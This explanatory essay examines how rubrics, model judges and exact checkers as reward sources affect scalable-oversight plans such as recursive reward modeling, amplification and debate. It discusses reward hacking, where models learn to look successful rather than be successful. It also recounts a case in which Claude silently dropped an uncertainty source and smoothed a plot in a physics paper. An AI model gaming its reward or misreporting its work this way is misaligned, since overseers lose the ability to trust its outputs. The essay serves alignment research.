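# What verifiers and rubrics mean for plans to oversee superhuman AI

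## Preference models, verifiers and rubrics as sources of reward

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge reliably without help. For example, a programmer who can tell whether a short script works may be unable to tell whether a hundred thousand lines of machine-written code contain a security hole, and their verdict would then be a poor training signal. Plans such as recursive reward modeling and amplification give the human evaluator AI assistants. Researchers developed these plans when they expected the training signal to come from human judgments. Since late 2024, developers have drawn a growing share of it from programs that check answers and from written criteria that a language model applies.

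That signal enters through reinforcement learning, which starts once the language model can already write fluent answers. The model writes a batch of answers to each prompt, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch's standard deviation. If every answer in the batch scores the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt, even if the answers differ in quality. Another term penalizes the model for drifting far from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the reward usually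 applies to the answer as a whole. The algorithm works the same way wherever the reward comes from.

### Preference reward models

A preference reward model learns from human choices between two outputs to give any output a score. Christiano and colleagues proposed the approach for reinforcement learning in general, where, in the account of *B-Pref* (2021), a teacher compares two segments of an agent's behavior. For language models the two things to compare are answers to the same prompt. Write r(chosen) for the score that the reward model gives the answer the person picked, and r(rejected) for the score of the other. Training minimizes

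loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

averaged over all the pairs. Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, and one can read that number as the predicted probability that the person prefers the first answer. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Only differences count. Adding 100 to every score leaves the loss where it was, so no particular score means "correct" or "good enough".

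Preference models are trained on human rankings of answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 40 contractors as labelers. They ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers split the labelers into groups and found that reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. The contractors worked from written instructions, but the loss uses only the rankings. The reward model therefore has to infer why one answer beat another, and nobody can tell from a score why the model gave it.

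The score a model trains on, whatever its source, is a proxy reward that stands in for the quality its trainers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving that quality, or while reducing it. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a narrower definition from Skalse and colleagues, which requires the true objective to fall as the proxy rises. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a grading model's score into the true reward, the grader's biases (such as toward long or flattering answers) and random noise, and treats growth in the bias part as hacking. Lambert distinguishes the problem from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, under the same measure. A model that has over-optimized a proxy also scores well on new examples, but the proxy does not accurately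 measure the intended quality.

### Exact checks

In mathematics and programming, trainers can often base the reward on an exact check of the output instead of a learned score. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The simplest check is answer matching, in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's response and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the problem's known answer and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a correct answer reached by a bad argument still gets a reward of 1.

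Unit tests are the usual check for code. They run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected results. Proof checking requires more of the model, which must write its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A proof checker then accepts the proof only if every step follows from what came before by the rules of the logic. This requires no answer key, but someone must still have written the theorem in the same language, in a form that captures what they meant.

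Yang and colleagues distinguish these checks from preference training by where humans contribute. For answer matching or a test suite, people supply the target attached to each task. In preference training, many human judgments are used to train a reward model, which trainers can reuse on tasks nobody has labeled. On this account, exact checks leave people with recurring work, since every new problem needs its own answer, tests or formal statement.

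A specification states, in prose or formal language, what an output must satisfy. A verifier checks whether an output meets the specification. In proof checking, the specification is the theorem statement and the verifier is the proof checker. In software testing, the specification is the expected results and the verifier is the program that runs the code and compares its results with them. Both verifiers are exact checkers, which are programs that give deterministic verdicts. The other kind of verifier is a model judge, a language model that decides whether an output meets a criterion.

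### Rubrics

Most requests to language models have no answer key or test suite. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt or one kind of task, and a model judge normally applies it. One training example in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to applying the right formula and another 5 to recommending about 150 milliequivalents, well below the 780 that the formula produces. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first has a weight of 4, and failing to mention the danger of overcorrection has a weight of −1.

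To turn the verdicts into a reward, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this score:

score = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

Suppose a rubric has two positive criteria with weights 5 and 3, and one fault with weight −2. The absolute weights add up to 10, and an answer earns 2 points for avoiding the fault. An answer that meets only the first criterion scores 5/10, or 0.5, if it commits the fault and (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7, if it doesn't. An answer that meets both positive criteria but commits the fault scores 0.8, so it beats the less complete answer without the fault. An empty answer scores 0.2 because it avoids the fault. Anything that no criterion covers doesn't affect the score.

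That last point concerns coverage, the degree to which a specification names everything that matters about an output. Gunjal and colleagues list comprehensive coverage as a design aim, meaning that a rubric should span accuracy, coherence, completeness, style and safety. If the bicarbonate rubric had no line about the dose, an answer that recommended a dangerous dose could lose no points for it, even if the judge made no mistakes.

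A verifier is sound if it does not accept outputs that fail the specification. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far several model judges fall short of this by comparing them with the majority vote of three frontier models, which they treat as a stronger judge but not as the truth. All the judges being tested graded answers to the same 1,000 medical prompts against the same rubrics. GPT-OSS-120B credited a criterion that the majority rejected in 4.8% of its verdicts, GPT-4o-mini in 10.3%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 37.1%. The same rubric can therefore produce quite different rewards depending on which model grades. A sound verifier can also apply an incomplete specification. For example, a proof checker may be perfectly sound while the theorem statement leaves out a condition the mathematician cared about.

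Gunjal and colleagues point out that verifiable-reward training is formally a special case of their method, with a single criterion of weight 1. The algebra is right, but the two differ in how each criterion is scored 1 or 0. A program does the scoring in verifiable-reward training, while their method relies on a language model's judgment. *Autorubric* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing rubric rewards as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable.

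### From Tülu 3 to the practice of 2026

Tülu 3, an open training recipe that the research institute Ai2 published in November 2024, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In Lambert's summary, the recipe used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, and only then a short stage of verifiable-reward training on some 10,000 prompts to improve skills such as mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made verifiable-reward training the main part. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems at large scale until the gains on its benchmarks leveled off. The final stage still used preference reward models for general requests, alongside verifiable rewards.

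Anthropic's Constitutional AI used written principles indirectly in 2022. A language model chose between two answers according to a principle, and a preference reward model then learned from those choices. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, credit Mu and colleagues with showing in 2024 that rules in ordinary language could serve directly as rewards for safety training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (July 2025) extended the idea to medicine and science, with a separate rubric for each prompt.

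Its design has become something of a template. Gunjal and colleagues collected roughly 20,000 prompts in each field. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini then wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, aiming for 7 to 20 criteria. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 16 of its own answers per prompt, graded by GPT-4o-mini. They compared two ways of using the rubric. GPT-4o-mini either judged each criterion separately, with a weighted sum as the reward, or read the whole rubric and gave a single grade from 1 to 10.

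The second way worked better. It beat training on a judge's unaided 1-to-10 grade by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria that physicians wrote, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The margin was small, however, against a baseline in which the judge saw the reference answer and no rubric. A smaller experiment on HealthBench prompts gives an idea of how much the reference answers contribute:

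| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's grade, no reference answer, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric that a model wrote unaided did about as well as showing the judge a good answer. The best result required both a rubric and a good answer, and supervisors of a superhuman task might lack a good answer. In a further test, removing the rubric's importance labels raised the score slightly, and removing the negative criteria left it unchanged. The researchers suspect that useful negative criteria are hard for a model to write because it has to guess how the trained model will fail.

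One weakness of the HealthBench figures is that GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so any quirk of the judge that the model learned to exploit could raise both the training reward and the HealthBench score. Mahmoud and colleagues later reported that this judge gave false credit in 10.3% of medical verdicts and 19.8% of scientific ones, though on a different set of rubrics. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but easier to trust, because the score depends mostly on whether the model chose the correct letter.

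By mid-2026 the literature on rubrics was large enough to support several surveys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics as mainly an evaluation tool up to 2023 and increasingly a guide for training after that. Shan and Shao list rubric methods for ordinary text, for agents that carry out long tasks, and for images and audio. In some of these methods the criteria change during training, which lets the rubric keep up with the changing model. Shan and Shao warn that this risks feedback loops and drifting criteria. They also distinguish the generator, which writes a rubric, from the evaluator, which scores each criterion and can be a model judge, a verifier or a trained reward model.

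Model judgments are appealing partly because they cost less than human ones. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, and one from a capable model less than a cent. The September 2026 edition of his book treats preference training and verifiable rewards as parts of one toolkit, with rubrics for prompts that have no checkable answer. It also reports that human data is still used and that much of the industry regards it as a competitive advantage. Some developers now use reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each domain, then distill the specialists into a single model, as with Kimi K3, which had nine. The developers of the leading commercial models have not released full training details, so it is not publicly known how their reward divides among the three sources. The main evidence for the shift comes from open recipes.

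## What recursive reward modeling, amplification and debate assume about reward

Of the three main plans for scalable oversight, all from 2018, only recursive reward modeling needs a learned reward model by design. Amplification, at least in its original experiments, uses no reward. A model learns to copy answers that a person and several copies of the model worked out together. In debate, the reward is a judge's verdict on who won an argument. Amplification and debate were both expected to use learned reward models in some settings, but can run without them.

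### Recursive reward modeling

Most useful tasks don't come with a score. Go has a winner, but the goal of running a business exists only in the owner's intentions, which the owner may never have spelled out. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed splitting the problem in two. A reward model learns what the user wants from the user's feedback, and an agent learns to achieve it through reinforcement learning. The feedback can be comparisons, demonstrations or examples of a goal state, so a reward model trained on comparisons is one version of the idea.

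The user has to keep giving feedback while the agent trains. Leike and colleagues cite an Atari experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed.

The first of the plan's two assumptions is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". Leike and colleagues argue that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning models have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labeled examples. They add that some intentions "may lack a simple, crisp formalization", in which case a system would have to learn the specification because nobody could write it.

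If Leike and colleagues are right, the problem is worse for exact checkers than for rubrics. A criterion such as "explains the risk clearly" leaves clarity undefined, so the model judge applies whatever it learned about clarity in its own training. A test suite or a theorem statement leaves no room for that kind of judgment. But Leike and colleagues offer the point as a possibility and don't work through a case, so we can't tell from it how many tasks are like this.

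*Open Rubric System* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that reward for tasks without checkable answers should come from explicit reasoning under principles that people can inspect and edit, rather than from preferences reduced to an opaque number. Yet it still judges those principles by how well the system's choices agree with human preferences. The system averaged 89.4 across four reward-model benchmarks, 5.1 points above the best open model that outputs only a score.

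The second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. It can be easier because it takes less labor or fewer insights. Leike and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as finding it, but think it holds if the user also asks for an explanation.

Together the assumptions cover tasks that a user can evaluate alone. For tasks such as judging machine code or a change to a corporate network, the user needs help, which recursive reward modeling provides through previously trained agents. In step 1, the user trains an agent, A₁, with reward modeling on a task they can evaluate alone. In step k, the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helps the user evaluate the work of Aₖ. Aₖ₋₁ might summarize large amounts of data, look up relevant facts or solve a sub-problem that the user has separated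 out. The user then gives feedback, which trains a reward model for Aₖ.

One example of recursive reward modeling is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every reward would be too slow, so assistants summarize the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing the book. Another example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Its assistant checks five things, which would form a rubric if they were weighted: whether the experiments were done properly, and whether the paper is clear, interesting, novel and faithful to the results.

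In the original plan, the assistants inform a user, whose feedback trains the next reward model. Later summaries often describe the recursion differently. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) has a hierarchy of reward models, each supervised by a higher-level one, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) has models that predict human preferences giving feedback to other models. The difference matters if rubrics replace learned rewards, because a hierarchy made only of reward models would have nothing left, while assistants that help a person evaluate a novel could just as well help that person write or apply criteria for it.

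#### The decomposition has to be exhaustive

The user must decide which parts of an evaluation to hand to assistants and how to combine the results. Leike and colleagues say that the parts must cover every aspect of the outcome, because the new agent might push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. For example, if the assistants check a novel's plot, grammar, characters and prose but nobody checks its originality, the agent could learn to retell an existing book.

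Recursive reward modeling already faced the problem of writing a rubric with full coverage in 2018, seven years before *Rubrics as Rewards*. In 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues found that stronger verification alone did not prevent reward hacking when the rubric left out important failures. The 2018 version has one advantage over a weighted sum of criteria, which can't penalize a flaw that none of its criteria cover. A user who reads the assistants' reports on a novel can still mark it down for something that no assistant looked at.

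Leike and colleagues also suggest a remedy in which one agent, A₂, proposes a decomposition and another, A₁, criticizes it by naming aspects it omits. Alternatively, feedback on the decomposition could come from real-world outcomes. The critic makes omissions less likely, but somebody still has to know when it has found enough of them, and A₁ is the agent from the simpler, narrower task.

#### Induction and accumulating errors

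The argument that this process produces agents that do what the user intends resembles a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for 1 and that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. The user can evaluate A₁ directly. If A₁ is trustworthy, its help lets the user evaluate A₂ well enough to make A₂ trustworthy too, and so on for each later agent.

Each step in recursive reward modeling is only approximately right, unlike the inductive step in a mathematical proof, which always holds. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. If each step had an independent 95% chance of going well, a chain of ten would have about a 60% chance of going well throughout. Leike and colleagues hope that training can dampen errors, for example by using several agents at once or agents that look for mistakes, and they claim that the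 induction holds provided the errors stay bounded. Replacing the reward model with a rubric wouldn't remove this condition, because an assistant that misjudges a criterion, or drafts a bad one, would still pass its error up the chain.

### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, were after tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, where a person can neither demonstrate the right behavior nor judge it. The person's job in their plan is to break a question into easier ones. Call the person H and the model in training X. Four processes run in parallel:

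1. H takes a question, puts subquestions to copies of X, reads the answers and composes a final answer. The system records every move.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, with copies of X, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to give those final answers directly, without the subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so H can handle only questions that need no help. X learns to copy H's answers to those questions. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers too, and the process repeats with gradually harder questions. The training in the fourth process is ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, and no part of the procedure uses a score.

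Christiano and colleagues say that in amplification, the objective that defines a good answer is implicit in the way the human expert, H, coordinates copies of the model, X. In their transit example, H compares two designs by asking about usefulness, cost and possible risks. Each of these splits further, so cost includes construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable, and X is supposed to learn these along with the facts. A rubric for transit designs might have the same headings, but its author would have to assign each a weight in advance. In amplification, H can weigh cost against disruption differently for each pair of designs and never needs to state a general rule.

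Christiano and colleagues ran small experiments on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, each of 64 items points to another, and the question is where you end up after following the pointers up to 63 times. A question about following 20 pointers can be split into two questions about following 10, with the second starting where the first ends. A hand-written program played the part of H. X learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though with about twice the computation per question. The program had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, while direct training took tens of millions of labeled examples.

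Learning to split a problem can be much easier than learning to solve it, at least when a neat split exists. Christiano and colleagues say their experiments don't show whether people can decompose messy real tasks. The plan requires that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Even a 10% improvement would give the model something to learn from. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the ideal end point as a massive tree of humans consulting one another, and notes that the plan would fall short if hard problems take flashes of insight that such a tree can't reproduce.

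Amplification does not necessarily avoid a learned reward. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would learn a reward function from the combined system of H and X, then train X to maximize it. Hubinger therefore analyzes "imitative" amplification, in which X copies the combined system, separately from an approval-based kind. Leike and colleagues describe their own plan as amplification with reward modeling in place of supervised learning. Because the three 2018 plans overlap a good deal, we can only say firmly that the version of amplification tested in 2018 used no reward model.

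### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AI agents see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss. Each agent trains to raise its chance of winning, so the judge's verdict is the reward.

The judge works from an instruction in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues suggest that the winner should be the agent "who said the most useful true thing". This single criterion is very broad, so the agents must work out which considerations bear on a particular question. If Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali, Alice can reply that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob can answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need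 a rubric that mentions passports, because Alice has a reason to bring them up.

Irving and colleagues would use a learned model only to save time. When there are too many debates for people to judge, they would train a model to predict the human verdict. They expect this to take less data than training the debaters, since they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The model would effectively be a preference reward model, but it would stand in for a verdict that a person could also give.

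The main assumption behind debate is that lying in the game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question and list reasons for doubt. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and some good arguments may use concepts that the judge can't follow.

#### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues use an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, to explain why a weak judge might be able to supervise strong agents. They replace the human judge with a fast program, H, that outputs yes or no. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. (This H is a judge, unlike the person H in amplification.)

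If H must answer a question q by itself, it can handle only easy problems, a class called P. If an agent proposes an answer x and H only checks it, H can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once may take extremely long, but checking a proposed route is quick. In symbols, the question becomes ∃x H(q, x), or "there is an x that H accepts". Irving and colleagues liken this to ordinary reinforcement learning, where a single agent produces something and a judge scores it.

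Adding an opponent changes the formula to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means there is an answer x that H accepts whatever reply y the opponent makes. Finding the best vacation spot has this form if H can compare any two places, since no other place beats the best one. Each further turn adds another ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for every"). If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate covers the class PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

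Counting prime numbers shows how such a debate can be short. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and after about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number, which H tests for primality. H does a little addition and one test instead of counting all the primes, and Alice can win only by telling the truth at the start.

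The theorem behind this is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is an H for which perfect play gives the right answer. Irving and colleagues stress that the theorem is only an analogy, since real agents won't play perfectly. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras later pointed out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the original framework also assumed an honest debater could simulate other AI systems for exponentially many steps.

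The assumption most relevant to rubrics and checkers is that "someone can choose an H", the standard the judge applies. Choosing H is easy for primes because mathematicians have defined what a prime is. For transit systems, H reflects somebody's view of what makes one design better than another. If H gives no weight to noise, neither agent gains by mentioning it, and more rounds of debate won't help. Debate can extend a good standard to questions the judge could never work through alone, but it has to start from that standard. Leike and colleagues use the same analogy for recursive reward modeling, where each extra level of assistance adds one more alternation, and the same limit applies.

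#### Judges without preferences

The only experiment in the debate paper used no human preferences. The judge was an image classifier that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Two debaters saw the whole digit, committed to different labels (one true, one false), and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits correctly from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

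Part of that gain came from giving the judge an easier question, a choice between two labels instead of ten. When the judge could choose any of the ten digits and every wrong choice counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The honest debater still had an advantage, but a smaller one. The debaters also couldn't lie about what a pixel looked like, which a debater using words could do.

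Irving and colleagues also describe AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. A novice can't tell whether a move is brilliant, but if two strong players continue to the end, anybody can count the score. Debate therefore allowed for exact verdicts from the beginning, wherever an argument can continue until it reaches something a program can settle.

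### An early trial on whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried these ideas on a task that takes people a long time to judge. They describe their method as a form of both amplification and recursive reward modeling. A simple program cut each book into an average of about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarized each passage, then summarized the summaries in groups until one was left. Human labelers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate and chose between pairs of its attempts. The researchers trained a preference reward model on those choices and used it to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

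The lower-level summaries assisted the labelers. To judge a summary of several chapters, a labeler read summaries of the chapters' parts instead of the chapters. Each judgment would have been more than 50 times as expensive if labelers had read whole books.

For the final test, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the model's were significantly worse on average and often read like lists of events.

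Two summarization results give some support to the assumption that evaluating is easier than producing. Labelers took a third as long to compare two summaries as to write one, and a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 written summaries. But both results concern short passages that the labelers could read in full, so they provide little evidence about work that is beyond the judge's ability.

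The evidence on accumulating errors is less encouraging. Summaries of full books scored well below those written at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to mistakes compounding as summaries are combined. Training on every level worked no better than training on just the opening passages and the first summary that combined them. The last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. A current model would surely write better summaries, since GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at once, but the way the errors arose has little to do with the model's age.

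Labelers judged each summary against the text directly below it rather than the whole book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's "hand". The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Labelers further up could not catch this mistake. Wu and colleagues also worry about a resentment that builds through details too minor for any chapter summary. Each summary could then pass inspection while the final one missed a main theme of the book. An evaluation can therefore cover every page without being exhaustive in the sense that Leike and colleagues require.

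### What a new source of reward would replace

When a rubric replaces the reward model in recursive reward modeling, the method assumes that somebody can write down what users want, rather than that a system can learn it. It still assumes that evaluating an output is easier than producing it, because a person or a model must decide whether the output meets each criterion. An exact checker removes the need for that judgment, but only for tasks where one exists. Yang and colleagues note that the evidence for rewards that scale comes mostly from mathematics and code, where outcomes are easy to check. In 2018, Leike and colleagues considered formal proofs of an agent's behavior. They suggested that a learned model could supply the specification, and warned that a proof would then be only as useful as the specification was accurate.

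Verifiers change amplification even though the plan has no reward in it. Christiano and colleagues remark that with an external measure of quality, humans would not need to propose decompositions, since an AI could search for whatever worked best. So when a task has an exact checker for the final answer, amplification is not needed to provide the training signal, though splitting up questions could still help people write the specification. Debate changes least, since its reward was always a verdict under a stated rule.

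| Plan | What the human supplies | What is learned | If a rubric gives the reward | If an exact checker gives the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modeling | Feedback on outcomes, with assistants' help, and a way of dividing the evaluation | A reward model and an agent at each step | Written criteria replace the reward model; assistants help to draft and apply them | Nobody has to evaluate the output; assistants can help to check the specification |
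| Amplification | Subquestions and a way of combining the answers | A model that answers questions and one that imitates the human; in some versions a reward model | The model trains for a score and no longer copies answers; value judgments once implicit in combining answers become criteria and weights | Decomposition is no longer needed for the training signal, but can help in writing the specification |
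| Debate | A verdict on who won, under a written instruction | The debaters; optionally a model that predicts the verdict | The instruction becomes a list of criteria, and the agents argue over whether an answer meets them | A program decides the winner, as the rules do in Go |

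## The case that oversight becomes easier and the case that the difficulty only moves

Rubrics and exact checkers could make oversight easier by reducing the hours people spend on each output, the expertise they need, or the number of bad outputs they miss. A change can reduce one of these without reducing the others.

*Benchmarking real work* (2026) proposes a way to reduce the time engineers spend on grading. A software engineer records the state of a project before starting a piece of work. Afterwards, an AI system turns the finished work into an executable specification and a list of conditions for a model judge. Because the engineer has just done the work, checking the judge takes much less time than grading from scratch. But the method still needs an engineer who can do the task. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* also describes a shortage of time. People could still understand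 current models' behavior by reading transcripts, but the transcripts are long, and it describes model assistance as useful for getting through them.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a separate worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They warn that AI systems doing safety research could make systematic errors that nobody catches, even if the systems aren't trying to sabotage the work. Random grading mistakes partly cancel out over many outputs, but if graders always miss the same kind of mistake, training can make that mistake more common.

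### The argument that oversight becomes easier

Somebody who expects specifications and verifiers to help could argue as follows:

1. People write a specification once, and they can read and correct it before training starts.
2. A single criterion is narrower than a whole output, so it is easier to check.
3. An exact checker can give the right verdict on a solution that no person could follow.
4. When an output gets a score it doesn't deserve, people can trace the error to a criterion and fix it.
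5. Therefore people can supervise work that they couldn't judge as a whole, in less time and with fewer undetected errors.

A doctor who reads a rubric for acidosis cases can notice that it omits the dose before the model writes any answers. Nobody can check the standard in advance this way in preference training, because it is spread over thousands of choices between answers. A written specification saves the most time when it covers a whole kind of task, and less when every prompt needs its own rubric or answer key.

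The claim about single criteria resembles the idea behind amplification. "Does the paper say how many experiments the researchers ran?" is easier to answer than "Is this a good paper?" But the whole argument works only if the answers to the narrow questions together give the right answer to the broad one.

Only the premise about exact checkers gives any hope of checking solutions that humans can't understand. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023) gave the example of chess, where anybody can see who won, as in Go. Similarly, a proof checker can accept a proof that no mathematician has managed to read.

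A rubric makes errors easier to trace because the score comes with a verdict on each criterion. If answers keep earning points for "cites evidence" with citations that don't exist, an auditor can find that criterion and rewrite it. But the auditor won't look unless someone already suspects that the scores are wrong.

### The argument that the difficulty only moves

A skeptic could start from different premises:

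1. Every reward has to get its account of good work from somewhere, whether from people's choices, a written specification or what a model has already learned.
2. People who can't rank superhuman outputs can't list everything that matters about them either.
3. A criterion without an exact check needs a judge that has learned what the criterion means.
4. If a grader can't tell good work from work that only looks good, training rewards both equally.
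5. Therefore the old difficulties return in the specification and the judge.

The premise about graders comes from a LessWrong curator, who argued in the forum discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that training can favor one strategy over another only if the grader can distinguish their results. The curator applies this to every kind of grader, including Python programs, models and people. Since looking successful usually takes less effort than being successful, a model that gains nothing extra by doing the real work will tend to learn to look successful instead.

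The premise about listing what matters is more open to dispute, because ranking and listing are different skills. I may not know which of two chess moves is better, yet I can state exactly what counts as checkmate. The skeptic can answer that chess has fixed rules, while nobody has settled what makes a theory of consciousness or a plan for a new city good. Writing a rubric in advance can also be harder than ranking outputs, because a reader may recognize a fault on seeing it that they would never have thought to include.

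The skeptic's premises also don't establish how large the difficulty is after it moves. A judge that must learn the meaning of "reports every experiment" may have less to learn than a reward model that must learn what makes a paper good. To conclude that the difficulty *only* moves, the skeptic would need to show that writing the specification and building the judge are together as hard as the original problem.

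Much of both arguments can be true. A rubric could save thousands of hours and still leave the worst errors undetected. The arguments conflict over whether people can find what is missing from a specification by reading it, and whether a narrow criterion stays easy to check when the output is far beyond the abilities of the person or model checking it.

### One research paper under three kinds of reward

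Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude to write a paper on high-energy theoretical physics. According to his account, which a commenter quotes in the same forum discussion, Claude eventually found no more errors when he asked it to double-check. He then asked for a plot with a band showing the uncertainty from three sources, known as hard, jet and soft. Claude left out the hard variations as too large, then smoothed the curve. Schwartz thought the plot looked great until he found out what Claude had done.

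If a model were trained on a thousand papers like this one using preference labels, a physicist would read the papers in pairs and pick the better of each two. A narrow band and a smooth curve make a result look more precise, so the physicist may well choose the paper with the fault, and the reward model may learn to score neat plots highly.

The faulty plot would meet a rubric criterion such as "the main plot shows an uncertainty band". If the criterion instead said that the band must combine the hard, jet and soft uncertainties, a model judge with access to the code would have a good chance of catching the omission. But whoever writes the rubric has to know that these three sources matter and think to name them.

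An exact check could rerun the paper's code and confirm that it produces every number and plot in the text. This would expose any number the model made up. But this paper would still pass, because code that leaves out a source of uncertainty reproduces its own plot.

The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. In this example, 100 of the thousand papers leave out a source of uncertainty and another 100 contain made-up numbers. A physicist spends four hours on each of 500 pairs. The rubric takes 40 hours to write, and physicists spend another 100 hours checking a sample of the judge's verdicts. The rerunning program takes 60 hours to build, plus half an hour per paper to list the results it must reproduce.

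| Source of the reward | Expert hours | What the experts need to understand | Missing uncertainties overlooked | Made-up numbers overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | 2,000 | Each paper as a whole | 60 | 90 |
| Rubric that requires an uncertainty band | 140 | What papers in the field need | 100 | 80 |
| Rubric that also names the three sources | 140 | The same, and where the uncertainty comes from | 20 | 80 |
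| Exact check that reruns the code | 560 | Which results the code must reproduce | 100 | 0 |

Both rubrics take the same amount of time, but one extra phrase cuts the number of papers that pass without stating an uncertainty from 100 to 20. The phrase makes no difference for made-up numbers. If every paper needed its own rubric, and each took an hour, using rubrics would take 1,100 hours instead of 140.

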